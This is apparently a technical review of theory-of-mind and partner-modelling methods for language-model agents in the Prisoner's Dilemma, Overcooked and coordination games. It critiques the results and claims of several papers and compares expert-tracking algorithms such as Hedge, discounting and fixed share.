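An agent has to change course twice with partners who defect until punished. It first has to defect, because if it keeps cooperating it gets exploited for the whole episode. It then has to notice that the partner has become willing to cooperate, and stop defecting. If the partner starts by copying the agent's punishing move, the agent may have to cooperate once for almost no reward before the partner does too. Cross and colleagues call the first step "corrective punishment" and report that Hypothetical Minds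 then shifted to forgiving cooperation. It earned 42.1 with the noiseless version of this partner, compared with 36.8 for PlanReAct and 38.7 for OPRE. OPRE's score is again close to what it earned with the steady defector, which suggests that it never stopped punishing the partner.

Compared with PlanReAct, the module added 10.3 points with tit-for-tat and about 5 with each of the other three reciprocating partners. The gain with noisy tit-for-tat is less than two standard errors, so five episodes are too few to be sure of it. The module made no clear difference with partners who always cooperate or always defect.

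### Unconditional cooperators and grim partners

An agent that never defected would earn about the same with the unconditional cooperator, the tit-for-tat partner and both grim partners. Hypothetical Minds earned 78.7 with the cooperator, 52.5 with tit-for-tat, and 31.6 and 27.8 with the grim partners, so it must have defected against some of them.

Defecting raised the agent's score with the cooperator. That score was about one and a half times its score with the tit-for-tat partner, close to the ratio between the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator (4.03 per encounter) and cooperating with one (2.81). The agent apparently worked out which of the two partners it could exploit. The other language agents did about as well with the cooperator, and Reflexion did better, so this result didn't require the theory-of-mind module.

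The same willingness to defect lowered the agent's scores with the grim partners, with whom Agapiou and colleagues recommend simply cooperating. The agent averaged 31.6 with the stricter one, with an unusually large standard error of 4.7. Four episodes at about 27 and one at about 50 would produce almost exactly these figures, which would mean that cooperation survived in only one of the five episodes. Some of the defections may have been accidental. The agent's path sometimes leads over boxes of the wrong colour, so it could arrive with mostly red ones even when it meant to cooperate.

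### The partner who stops cooperating

An outdated belief should do the most damage with the partner who cooperates for a while and then defects. Hypothetical Minds scored 20.9 with this partner, compared with 24.9 to 28.4 for the other language agents and 38.3 for OPRE. Agents should score higher with this partner than with a steady defector because it cooperates at first. ReAct scored 4.4 points higher, Reflexion 3.0 and PlanReAct 2.4. Hypothetical Minds scored 1.0 lower, so it lost whatever it had gained in the opening. Plain tit-for-tat, which doesn't model the partner, would have lost only one encounter when the partner switched.

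Cross and colleagues don't isolate the cause, and at least four explanations are possible.

First, an outdated belief could delay the agent's response. For some time after the switch, most encounters in the record are still cooperative, so the language model could treat the first few defections as mistakes and keep predicting cooperation. But under the scoring rule, a validated hypothesis loses that status after one wrong prediction, so the delay would have to come from the model's new guesses.

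The agent may instead have predicted the defections correctly and cooperated anyway to try to win the partner back. This works with tit-for-tat, but with a partner who has stopped cooperating for good, each attempt earns 0.69 instead of 1.47. Under this explanation, the agent would be right about the partner's next move but wrong about how the partner reacts. The good results with partners who defect until punished give this explanation some support, because they show that the agent can revise its view of a partner who changes. However, those partners change after the agent punishes them, which may make the change easier to recognise.

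The other agents may also have done better without detecting the change in their partner. An agent that defects most of the time loses little when its partner starts defecting. Among the language agents, ReAct and Reflexion scored lowest with tit-for-tat and highest with this partner, as one would expect if they defected more throughout. OPRE's scores fit the same pattern.

Cross and colleagues attribute OPRE's lead in the game as a whole to Hypothetical Minds' slow collection of boxes. They observed that the agent often crosses the map for boxes that had been closer to where it started. Bhatia, in *Boosting Embodied Reasoning in LLMs in Multi-agent Mixed Incentive Environments*, measured this in an early version of the agent. Over 200 steps with the unconditional cooperator, its plans took 26.5 steps on average, while the best plans for collecting the same boxes took 13.2. The agent also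 tended to wait in the centre of the map for its partner. Slower collection means fewer encounters, and the partner can fire before the agent has the boxes it wanted.

Slowness probably explains part of the gap to OPRE, but it is a poor explanation for the gap to the other language agents, because they use the same Subgoal module. Those agents were at most 2.1 points ahead of Hypothetical Minds with the steady defector, but 4.0 to 7.5 points ahead with the partner who turns to defection.

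I think excessive forgiveness and the competitors' readiness to defect explain the scores better than slowness does, but we can't tell from the rewards alone. We could tell from a log of the agent's predictions and plays after the switch, because an agent with an outdated belief would predict green, while a forgiving one would predict red and collect green itself. Bhatia reports that the early version predicted the partner's next inventory correctly 72% of the time, but this is an average over one episode with each of the ten partners.

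### OPRE's lead and the paper's claims

On the published scores, OPRE has the highest average and the best result with eight of the ten partners. Hypothetical Minds leads only with tit-for-tat and with the partner who turns to noiseless tit-for-tat after punishment. Cross and colleagues acknowledge in their results section that OPRE did best overall in this game, but some of their summaries say otherwise:

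- Their list of contributions has the agent significantly outperforming both language-model and reinforcement-learning agents "in every environment". This is wrong for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The introduction is more accurate, claiming an advantage over the reinforcement-learning agents in three of the four games.
- The introduction also claims a win over the language agents in a majority of scenarios in every game. Here it was five out of ten.
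- The results section credits the agent with the highest reward "in 5/10 scenarios", which is true only among language agents.
- The same section gives it the highest score of all models with both tit-for-tat partners. With the noisy one, OPRE scored 47.8 and Hypothetical Minds 46.7, a difference well within the error.

Bhatia concluded from single episodes that the early version at least matched the reinforcement-learning agents with every partner. The later test with five episodes does not support this conclusion.

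### Own payoff, joint payoff and mutual cooperation

A player can earn a high reward in this game by cooperating, by exploiting a cooperator or by meeting the partner more often. The table gives the payoffs for one encounter in which each player holds five boxes of one colour and one of the other.

| What happens | Agent | Partner | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2.81 | 2.81 | 5.62 |
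| Agent exploits a cooperator | 4.03 | 0.69 | 4.72 |
| Both defect | 1.47 | 1.47 | 2.94 |

An agent's own payoff is highest when it exploits its partner, but the joint payoff is highest when both cooperate. The rate of mutual cooperation is the share of encounters in which both players hold mostly green. Hypothetical Minds earned 78.7 points with the unconditional cooperator, one of its best results. It could have earned them by exploiting the partner in about 20 encounters, for a joint total of about 92 points, or through mutual cooperation in about 28, for a joint total of about 157. Its much lower score with the tit-for-tat partner suggests that it exploited the cooperator, which would probably make this one of its least cooperative results.

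Cross and colleagues measured only the agent's own payoff, which they also prompt it to maximise. Agapiou and colleagues chose the same main measure for Melting Pot, partly because joint payoff is useless in zero-sum games, where it is always zero. They also proposed reporting the partners' earnings separately, as a sign of how an agent might affect people. Without those figures, the evidence that the module increases cooperation is limited to the higher scores with reciprocating partners and Cross and colleagues' descriptions of how the agent played.

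### The same agent without a map

A later experiment does show the moves, and they look quite different. In *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026) rebuilt Hypothetical Minds with GPT-4o to compare it with their own agent. They used a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which players choose their moves directly, so slow collection can't affect the results. The payoffs are double the usual ones. With their tit-for-tat partner, which always defects in the last round, always cooperating earns 54 points and always defecting earns 28.

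In this version, Hypothetical Minds fell into repeated mutual defection with a tit-for-tat partner. Liu and colleagues say it defected first for the immediate gain and then failed to restore cooperation. Bhatia had found that the GPT-4 version almost always cooperated first. GPT-4o without any module earned more than Hypothetical Minds when paired with a grim partner and with each of two language-model partners.

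The two experiments differ in the language model, the length of the game and how the agent combines its hypotheses, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. The prompt may matter too, because Cross and colleagues instructed their agent to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. PlanReAct earned less with tit-for-tat despite having the same model and instructions, so the module did contribute to the good result on the map. But a module that predicts the partner's next move doesn't by itself make an agent cooperate.

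## BayesBeliefAgent: replanning only when the partner contradicts the estimate

Unlike Hypothetical Minds, which waits for an encounter, BayesBeliefAgent checks its estimate of the partner at every step, but it interrupts its own plan only when the partner does something unlikely under that estimate. Goel and colleagues presented it in August 2026 and compared this trigger with three others in Overcooked, a fully cooperative game in which no partner could gain by misleading the agent.

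### The kitchens and the partners

In this version of Overcooked, two cooks make burritos from rice, a tortilla, and steak or mushrooms. An episode lasts 2,400 steps. A language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) chooses the agent's next task from a list of 27, which Goel and colleagues call skills, and ordinary code carries it out. The harness normally calls the model again only when the skill ends or reaches its limit of 30 steps.

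Goel and colleagues trained 12 partner programs by trial and error, rewarding or penalising certain jobs to give each program its own preferences. Four "logistics" partners differ in their preferences for plating food and washing plates, four "cooking" partners in their preferences for boiling rice and chopping, and four "sourcing" partners in their preferences for fetching mushrooms and rice. These preferences stay the same for the whole episode, but the partner's current job changes. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent reacts when its partner moves from chopping to washing, which is a smaller and more visible change than a cooperator turning into a defector.

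### Estimating the partner's current skill

The agent sees the partner's moves but not the skill behind them. It keeps a probability for each of six broad skills: preparing meat or mushrooms, preparing rice, handling plates, assembling, serving, and passing things along. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule.

The agent computes the probability of each move under each skill by using its own movement code as a stand-in for the partner's. For example, it assumes that a partner preparing rice is as likely to step left as it would be itself if it were preparing rice in the same situation. A partner who prepares rice by an unusual route will therefore seem to be doing something else.

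The agent sets the starting probabilities by counting how many times the partner has completed each skill so far in the episode, then adding one to each count so that no skill starts at zero. If the partner has prepared meat four times and served twice, the counts become 5 for meat, 3 for serving and 1 for each of the other four skills. They add up to 12, so meat starts at 5/12, or 42%, serving at 25% and each of the others at 8%.

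Whenever the partner visibly completes a skill, the agent adds it to the count and starts again from these probabilities. Within a skill, it uses at most the last ten moves. Older behaviour affects the estimate only through the count of past skills, which one or two clear moves can outweigh. The agent therefore avoids the slow reaction of the simple Bayesian player in the opening section.

### Five conditions for an interruption

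The agent breaks off its current skill and asks the language model for a new one only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Unlikely action: the partner's recent moves have a combined probability below 0.04 under the skill that the agent considered most likely.
2. Stable estimate: the same skill has been the most likely one for three updates in a row.
3. Enough confidence: that skill had a probability of at least 0.65 before the latest move.
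4. Skill in progress: the agent is in the middle of a skill, so there is something to interrupt.
5. No recent interruption: at least six steps have passed since the last one.

Stability and confidence are required because a surprising move means little if the agent had no firm expectation. The six-step pause stops the agent from replanning before the new plan has had any effect.

The combined probability is a product, so it shrinks with every move the agent includes. For ten moves with a probability of 72% each, it is less than 4%. It is therefore more likely to fall below a fixed threshold late in a skill than early on, even if the partner is no more erratic.

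### One interruption, step by step

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that its partner is preparing meat and has believed this for several updates, so it has gone to wash plates. The partner now turns away from the grill and takes two steps towards the dirty plates. Each step has a probability of 0.15 if the partner is preparing meat and 0.8 if it is handling plates. For simplicity, these are the only two possibilities, and the partner's earlier moves fitted the estimate almost perfectly.

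| | Before | After first step | After second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "preparing meat" | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "handling plates" | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Combined probability of the steps under "preparing meat" | – | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The first step is odd but doesn't cross the threshold. The second lowers the combined probability to about 0.02. Just before the second step, "preparing meat" was still the leading estimate at 0.78, so the confidence and stability conditions also hold. The agent stops walking to the sink, updates its estimate, and gives the language model the new one, in which the partner is probably handling plates. The model can now choose something else, such as preparing rice.

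The agent has to test for a contradiction before it updates. After the update, "handling plates" is the leading estimate, and the two steps fit it well, with a combined probability of 0.64. An agent that tested then would find no contradiction and carry on to the sink, although it now believed its partner was going there too.

The rule catches abrupt departures from a confident estimate better than gradual ones. If the agent in the example had started out only 80% sure of "preparing meat", the first step would have lowered that to 43% and made "handling plates" the most likely. The combined probability would still have been 0.15, too high for an interruption, and the following steps would have confirmed the new estimate. The agent would have kept its old plan despite the changed estimate, because no step contradicted its beliefs strongly enough to trigger replanning.

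### Four triggers compared

Goel and colleagues also tested the same agent with three other triggers. The first interrupted it every ten steps. The second interrupted it whenever the partner completed a skill or was holding a relevant item. The third used a separate language model to monitor the partner and decide when a new plan was needed. The table lists the average reward in two of the kitchens, with the number of interruptions per episode in brackets.

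| Kitchen and partners | Contradiction | Every ten steps | Partner events | Language model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 1533 (2.0) | 1490 (43) | 1510 (169) | 1480 (119) |
| Open, cooking | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15) | 304 (50) | 403 (34) |
| Open, sourcing | 1420 (3.0) | 1395 (51) | 1370 (115) | 1400 (98) |
| Ring, logistics | 663 (1.6) | 695 (67) | 629 (107) | 721 (97) |
| Ring, cooking | 231 (7.5) | 218 (76) | 202 (88) | 201 (111) |
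| Ring, sourcing | 506 (9.3) | 416 (53) | 455 (111) | 558 (103) |

The contradiction trigger did about as well as the others with far fewer interruptions, but it did not clearly earn more. With logistics partners in the Open kitchen, it beat the ten-step clock by 43 points, but its own reward had a standard deviation of 410, which gives a standard error of roughly 90 points over five runs with each of four partners. The clock was well ahead with the cooking partners in Open, and the language-model judge earned the most with two of the three groups in Ring.

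In the third kitchen, Forced Coordination, the cooks depend closely on each other, and every version earned fewer than 20 points. Those results are weak evidence about triggers, because the agent could hardly do the task.

Model calls also fall by a smaller proportion than interruptions, because the harness consults the language model after every completed skill as well. With a limit of 30 steps per skill, an episode of 2,400 steps needs at least 80 such calls. Going from 43 interruptions to 2 is still a real saving, but it doesn't cut the agent's total calls by a factor of twenty. The saving over the language-model judge is larger than the difference in interruptions, because the judge also uses model calls when it decides to leave the plan alone.

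### The belief–action gap

Goel and colleagues measure the belief–action gap, the share of decisions in which an agent judges its partner correctly but chooses or continues a skill that doesn't complement the partner's. For example, an agent adds to the gap when it correctly believes its partner is washing plates but keeps washing plates itself.

These are the averages over the three groups of partners:

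| | Open, BayesBeliefAgent | Open, comparison agent | Ring, BayesBeliefAgent | Ring, comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about the partner's skill | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Complementary skill within three steps of a contradiction | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Same skill as the partner | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

In the Open kitchen, the gap fell by half while accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement must come from acting on the estimate sooner, not from a better estimate. In Forced Coordination, the gap fell only from 0.47 to 0.42.

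The paper is not entirely clear about which agent BayesBeliefAgent was compared with. The main text names ProAgent, an existing language-model cook that doesn't interrupt its skills when the partner changes course. An appendix caption instead names BayesBeliefAgent with interruptions switched off, and the differences match those reported for that version to two decimal places. If the caption is right, the equal accuracy is unsurprising because both agents use the same estimator, and the comparison is cleaner because they differ only in whether they can interrupt a skill.

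The gap is also defined inconsistently, as a share of all decisions in the abstract but only of those in which the agent was right about its partner in the description of the metrics. Under the second definition, a gap of 0.41 with an accuracy of 0.78 means that about 32% of all decisions were mistakes of this kind. The choice of definition affects both agents almost equally, so the comparison holds either way.

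Before the evaluation, Goel and colleagues used the recipes to write, by hand, a fixed table of which skills count as complementary. If the partner is preparing rice, for example, the agent may prepare meat or mushrooms, handle plates or assemble. The table doesn't reflect what the kitchen needs at that moment, so an agent that helps with rice when rice is the only thing missing is still marked down.

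### Telling the planner or interrupting it

The estimate reaches the agent's behaviour in two ways. It appears as text in the language model's prompt, with suggestions for complementary skills, and it can trigger an interruption. Goel and colleagues tested each alone. These are the average rewards:

| Kitchen and partners | Both | Interruption only | Prompt text only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
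| Open, logistics | 1533 | 1405 | 1190 | 1080 |
| Open, cooking | 337 | 305 | 263 | 274 |
| Open, sourcing | 1420 | 1325 | 1110 | 1015 |
| Ring, logistics | 663 | 610 | 566 | 212 |
| Ring, cooking | 231 | 225 | 264 | 215 |
| Ring, sourcing | 506 | 475 | 439 | 607 |

Interruption alone beat prompt text alone in five of these six settings, even though the agent stops without telling the language model why. The prompt always includes the partner's position, what it is holding, and a simple guess at its intention, so when the harness requests a new plan, the model can often work out from the current scene what would be useful. Without an interruption, even a correct description of the partner has no effect until the next planning call.

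The evidence for an effect on reward is strongest in the Open kitchen, where adding interruptions to the prompt text raised the reward by 343 points with logistics partners (95% confidence interval 75 to 601) and by 310 with sourcing partners (42 to 566). In the other five comparisons, one of which pools all of Forced Coordination, the interval includes zero. The effect on the belief–action gap is clearer, as the interval for the reduction excludes zero in five of the seven comparisons. In Ring with sourcing partners, the version without any belief had the highest average reward, 607, but its standard deviation was 582.

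Two interruptions per episode seem too few to explain effects of this size directly. Breaking off two skills of at most 30 steps saves no more than 60 of the 2,400 steps, or 2.5% of the episode, yet the reward with logistics partners rose by 29%. With a stricter threshold of 0.02, the agent interrupted itself 0.8 times per episode and still earned 1450, 260 points more than without interruptions. A well-timed switch may have lasting benefits, since two cooks who fall into the same sequence of jobs could keep duplicating each other's work until something breaks the pattern. Chance may also account for part of the gain, given the wide intervals. A log of what both cooks did after each interruption would show which explanation is better.

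Goel and colleagues also varied the required confidence and the length of the pause, again with logistics partners in Open. Their default settings gave the highest reward and the smallest gap every time. The differences in reward were at most 83 points, so the exact settings don't seem to matter much there. The agent would probably need different settings in a game where accidental moves are more common.

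### Trained agents and the hand-written skill list

With logistics partners in the Open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent earned a reward of 1533, compared with 608 for the rebuilt Hypothetical Minds. Goel and colleagues also tested two agents trained specifically for this game, TALENTS and GAMMA, which were usually stronger than either. At least one of them beat BayesBeliefAgent in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partners. In Ring with sourcing partners, TALENTS earned 1237 and BayesBeliefAgent 506. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised the reward in some settings and lowered it in others.

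The list of skills is a more serious obstacle to using the method elsewhere. The designers wrote it by hand, and the probabilities always add up to one over the listed skills, so the agent assigns any unlisted behaviour to whichever listed skill fits best. A kitchen has a limited number of jobs, and each involves distinctive movements. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer would have to list strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim, and specify how likely each is to produce every move. The agent could mistake a partner with an unlisted strategy for a reciprocator as long as the partner's moves matched a reciprocator's.

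### A 75-step clock with human partners

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a theory-of-mind module that ran on a fixed schedule. Their agent used GPT-4o mini and made burgers with human partners in another version of Overcooked. The module ran every 75 steps of a 500-step game, so at most six times. Each time, it read the whole history of the game and its own previous conclusion, then wrote a short description of the person's habits and how the agent should adapt. Between updates, hand-written rules kept the agent moving, and the language model could give it new tasks every 25 steps.

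Infrequent updates make more sense for the partner's habits than for their current job. Someone who likes to handle the most urgent order first will probably still do so 75 steps later, but someone chopping lettuce will have finished long before then. If the partner's habits change, though, the agent may make several new plans from the old description before the module runs again.

The analysis covered 68 people, who each played three games with the module and three without. They knew there were two agents but not how the agents differed. Zhang and colleagues divided the people into groups by who could send messages. The table lists the average of each person's best score and the average agreement with "I feel the agent understands me" on a scale from 1 to 5.

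| Who could send messages | Score without module | Score with module | "Understands me" without | "Understands me" with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.75 | 165.00 | 3.75 | 3.94 |
| Only the agent | 168.53 | 169.71 | 3.47 | 3.59 |
| Only the person | 175.59 | 168.53 | 4.00 | 3.59 |
| Nobody | 177.22 | 180.83 | 3.44 | 3.83 |

The module made no significant difference to team scores in any group. The agent's share of the work rose by two percentage points. Across all the games, people felt better understood when the module was on, though the effect was small. Zhang and colleagues write that this was true in each group, but their averages show that people who could send messages and received none felt less understood with the module on. Those people may have expected the agent to follow their requests and judged it by whether it did.

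Before the human study, they tested the module with a scripted partner. Over ten games each, the team averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. The researchers call this a significant improvement, but the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. If it is real, the contrast with the human games could be due to people adapting to the agent. A scripted partner leaves all the adapting to the agent, but human participants reported watching what it did and adjusting to it, so their teams may coordinate well even if the agent doesn't adapt.

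The same team tested a faster-acting agent, whose theory-of-mind module again ran on a timer, in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). With human partners, the module raised the average score from 103 to 112 in one kitchen and from 152 to 161 in another. Each gain is about one standard error or less. People preferred the agent with the module in the first kitchen and the one without it in the second. With scripted partners, the module raised the average score for 10 of 17 language models and lowered it for the other 7.

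Neither study varied the update interval. A shorter interval might have helped, or the descriptions might have been too general to improve the agent's play however often the module wrote them. The ten-step interval used by Goel and colleagues provides only limited evidence, because it applied to replanning, while a separate calculation estimated the partner at every step.

### When the partner can gain by hiding a change

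In a mixed-motive game, unlike in a cooperative shared-kitchen task, a partner who plans to defect has a reason to behave as the agent expects until the defection succeeds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma on a map, for example, the partner could collect green boxes in the agent's view and red ones elsewhere. Every move the agent saw would fit its estimate, so it would find no contradiction until the payoff.

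A partner could also fake a change. In the worked example, two steps in an unexpected direction were enough to make the agent abandon its plan. A rival who wanted the agent to leave a patch of resources could behave predictably until the agent was confident, then feint. The six-step pause limits how often this works but doesn't prevent it.

In *Readable Minds* (2026), language-model agents used a model of their opponent to deceive in poker, a zero-sum game, but only when they had a lasting memory of earlier play.

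*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulated such deception in a mixed-motive game, using Bayesian players without language models. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers to share a sum of money, and both players get nothing if the receiver refuses. The receiver considers three kinds of sender. Two are self-interested and will raise a low offer after a refusal, and the third makes offers at random. Refusing a random sender's offer is pointless, because it has no effect on the next one. A deceptive sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer, which the two self-interested kinds would hardly ever make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and accepts whatever comes next, and the sender then cuts its offers sharply.

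Bayes' rule doesn't correct this mistake, because a random sender is equally likely to make any of the 11 possible offers. Under that hypothesis, a run of low offers is as probable as a mixed one. The contradiction test in BayesBeliefAgent wouldn't help either. The probability of a single offer is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is above the threshold of 0.04, but the joint probability of any two offers is 1/121, which is below it even when the sender really is random.

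Alon and colleagues instead had the receiver check whether the whole sequence of offers looked typical of a known kind of sender, and whether its own total earnings were in the expected range. If no known kind passed both checks, the receiver refused all further offers. This threat reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. But the sender could predict the checks, and it varied its offers just enough to keep posing as random for a while. Stricter checks left it less room to do this, but they also made the receiver stop playing with senders that really were random and lose what it would have earned from them.

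## Adaptive theory of mind: estimating how deeply the partner reasons

The deceptive sender in the sharing game succeeds because it reasons one step further than the receiver. It predicts what the receiver will believe, and the receiver doesn't model a sender who does this. The order of theory of mind is the depth of this nested reasoning. An order-0 player ignores its partner's mind, an order-1 player models an order-0 partner, an order-2 player models an order-1 partner, and so on. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a language-model agent that estimates its partner's order during play and adjusts to it. They tested it only in fully cooperative tasks, where both players gain from a good match.

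### Why two order-1 players collide

In the simplest task, two players choose A or B at the same time, without communicating. If they choose the same option, both get 0, and if they choose different options, both get 5. They play 15 rounds, so the maximum is 75 points each. Each player sees what the other chose in the previous round, and the game starts from a failure, for example with both at A. The three orders then reason as follows:

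- Order 0 treats the partner's last choice as a fixed part of the situation. The partner is at A, so it moves to B.
- Order 1 expects an order-0 partner, who will move to B. It therefore stays at A.
- Order 2 expects an order-1 partner, who will stay at A. It therefore moves to B.

Two order-1 players each wait for the other to move, so both stay at A and repeat the same reasoning after each failure for all 15 rounds. Two order-0 players fail because they switch together every time. When an order-0 player meets an order-1 player, one moves and the other stays. From then on each has a reason to repeat its choice, so they earn 5 in every round.

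Mu and colleagues ran each pairing 30 times with the model Llama 3.3 70B, and the results followed this logic exactly. Pairs whose orders differed by one scored 75. All other pairs scored 0, which is worse than the 37.5 that two players choosing at random would average.

In this game, an order-1 player always repeats its own last choice, while orders 0 and 2 both choose the opposite of the partner's last choice, so observation cannot distinguish order 0 from order 2. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, found the same problem in a simplified negotiation over a pool of items. A depth-0 player claims some of the items, a depth-1 player claims the rest, and a depth-2 player claims what the depth-1 player leaves, which is the same as the depth-0 claim. In the A-or-B game the confusion is harmless, because the same reply suits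 both orders. But the perfect scores then require only that one player switches and the other repeats its choice, not that either player estimates how deeply its partner reasons.

### Treating each order as an expert

The adaptive agent never asks the language model directly how deeply the partner reasons. It keeps three hypothetical partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and treats them as experts whose advice it can follow. At every move:

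1. Each expert predicts the partner's next action.
2. The agent adopts one of the three predictions.
3. The agent chooses the action that fits that prediction best.
4. After the partner has moved, the harness adds one error to the record of every expert that was wrong, whether or not the agent followed it.

Mu and colleagues tried two standard algorithms for choosing among the experts. Follow-the-Leader adopts the prediction of the expert with the fewest errors so far. Hedge gives each expert a weight, multiplies it by about 0.37 (e⁻¹) each time that expert makes an error, and picks an expert at random with probability proportional to its weight.

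The agent updates its estimate of how deeply the partner reasons at every move. Each nested prediction needs several model calls, so a single move can take up to seven calls, nearly as many as Hypothetical Minds makes after a whole encounter.

The other tasks were two navigation puzzles, in which two players cross a small grid without blocking each other, and an Overcooked kitchen where they make onion soup. The table gives points for the A-or-B game and the number of steps to finish for the other tasks, where lower is better. Failed runs count as the maximum number of steps.

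| Pair | A or B (of 75) | Grid 1 (max. 30) | Grid 2 (max. 30) | Overcooked (max. 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed orders, mismatched | 0 | 23–30 | 30 | 84–100 |
| Fixed orders, one apart | 75 | 6 | 7–8 | 44–51 |
| Follow-the-Leader with a fixed order | 70–75 | 6–8 | 7–11 | 44–52 |
| Hedge with a fixed order | 70–73 | 6–8 | 8–10 | 46–58 |
| Two Follow-the-Leader agents | 0 | 21 | 27 | 51 |
| Two Hedge agents | 68 | 8 | 9 | 51 |

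With partners of a fixed order, the adaptive agent did almost as well as a player whose order matched from the start. Follow-the-Leader scored 70 with an order-1 partner because it lost one round. It apparently starts with the order-0 expert when all three experts are tied, so it waited for a partner who was also waiting, then corrected itself.

Two Follow-the-Leader agents never coordinated in the A-or-B game. Both start by expecting the other to move, so both stay. Both then conclude that the partner is order 1 and move together, which makes the error counts equal again and restarts the cycle. Two Hedge agents break this cycle because their random choices soon make them act differently.

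In Overcooked, Mu and colleagues also paired different kinds of agents, including two that don't use language models. Follow-the-Leader finished fastest on average, at 48 steps, but Hedge and an agent trained by reinforcement learning both needed 49, so the lead is too small to mean much. Matching orders also mattered less when the players had three options instead of two and the language model's output was more random. In that setting, mismatched pairs scored between 35 and 66 points, and one matched pair scored only 46.5. Mu and colleagues made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show which change made the difference.

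### Twenty rounds to change its mind

Both algorithms add up errors from the beginning of the game and never discount them. Suppose the order-0 expert predicts a partner perfectly for 20 rounds while the order-1 expert is always wrong. The partner then changes, and order 1 is always right while order 0 is always wrong. The error counts start this second phase at 0 and 20, and take another 20 rounds to become equal. Until then, Follow-the-Leader keeps selecting the order-0 expert.

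Hedge is no faster. If the order-2 expert is wrong in all n rounds since the partner changed, Hedge then follows the order-1 expert with probability 1/(1 + e²⁰⁻ⁿ).

| Rounds since the change | Chance that Hedge follows the right expert |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.7% |
| 18 | 12% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 22 | 88% |

A harsher penalty for errors would make this transition more abrupt but wouldn't make it happen sooner, because the penalty applies equally to old and new errors. The delay also grows with the length of the record, so after 200 stable rounds the agent needs about 200 more to make the transition. Hypothetical Minds, whose scoring rule quickly discounts older rounds, would rank the new explanation higher after two rounds.

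The calculation assumes that the experts keep disagreeing, but they often stop. Once two players in the A-or-B game have coordinated, all three experts predict that the partner will repeat its choice, and the error counts stop changing. A partner could then switch from order 0 to order 1 without any visible effect. Mu and colleagues describe two Overcooked runs, one with an order-0 partner and one with an order-1 partner, in which the first four steps gave the agent no evidence of the partner's order. At the fifth step, both cooks headed for the pot. The order-0 partner tried to take the same spot as the agent, while the order-1 partner waited. Long records of one-sided evidence are more likely in games where the players never settle into a routine.

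### What the regret bound promises

Mu and colleagues write that Hedge can adapt to partners whose behaviour changes, and cite its regret bound. Regret, in the standard definition given by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. For N experts, T rounds and a learning rate η, which sets the penalty for an error, Hedge's expected regret is at most

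ln N / η + ηT/8

In the 40-round example, the order-0 and order-1 experts are each wrong 20 times. Hedge is also wrong about 20 times, so its regret is close to zero, even though it followed the wrong expert for almost the entire second half. An agent that switched experts as soon as the partner changed would have made hardly any mistakes. The regret bound still holds when the partner changes, but it compares Hedge only with agents that keep the same expert throughout.

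The bound does protect against the failure of the two Follow-the-Leader agents, because Hedge can't do that much worse than its best expert on average. Each Follow-the-Leader agent was wrong in all 15 rounds, although any single expert would have been wrong in only seven or eight. Hedge's good results with another adaptive agent support part of the claim, since both agents were changing from the start, but none of the experiments included a partner who changed after a long stable period.

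Mu and colleagues fix the learning rate η at 1, which weakens the guarantee in longer games. They state that regret grows with the square root of T, but this holds only if the designer lowers η as the game gets longer. With η fixed at 1, the bound is about T/8. The difference is almost nothing over 15 rounds, but over 400 rounds the bound is 51 errors instead of 15.

### Discounts, windows and reserved weight

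Learning theorists deal with outdated evidence in several ways. One is to discount old errors, for example by multiplying all the counts by 0.9 after each round. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction* (2026) describes discounting as an established way to emphasise recent losses when conditions drift. Another is to count only the errors from the last few rounds (a sliding window). *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (2017) reports that both methods achieve a regret of about √(ΓT) against the best choice at each step, where Γ is the number of stable periods. That result is for a harder problem, in which the learner sees only the outcome of the option it chose.

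A further remedy, called fixed share, reserves some weight for every expert. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced it for cases where the best expert changes over time. After each round, the learner scores the experts as Hedge does, rescales the weights v so that they add up to one, and then redistributes a small share α equally:

new weight = α/N + (1 − α) · v

With three experts and α = 0.05, no expert's weight can fall below about 1.7%, so an expert with a terrible record can recover quickly. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes that the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating when α is zero. The 5% chance of a switch that sped up the Bayesian player in the opening section works the same way.

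Applied to the example, the remedies shorten the delay considerably:

| Method | Rounds until the right expert leads, after 20 stable rounds | After 200 stable rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-Leader or Hedge | 21 | 201 |
| Discount of 0.9 per round | 6 | 7 |
| Window of 10 rounds | 6 | 6 |
| Hedge with fixed share, α = 0.05 | 4 | 4 |

If the partner never changes, all of these methods reduce accuracy somewhat. Fixed share would keep taking about one prediction in 20 from a wrong expert indefinitely, and with a short window, a few accidental moves can be mistaken for a change in the partner's order of reasoning.

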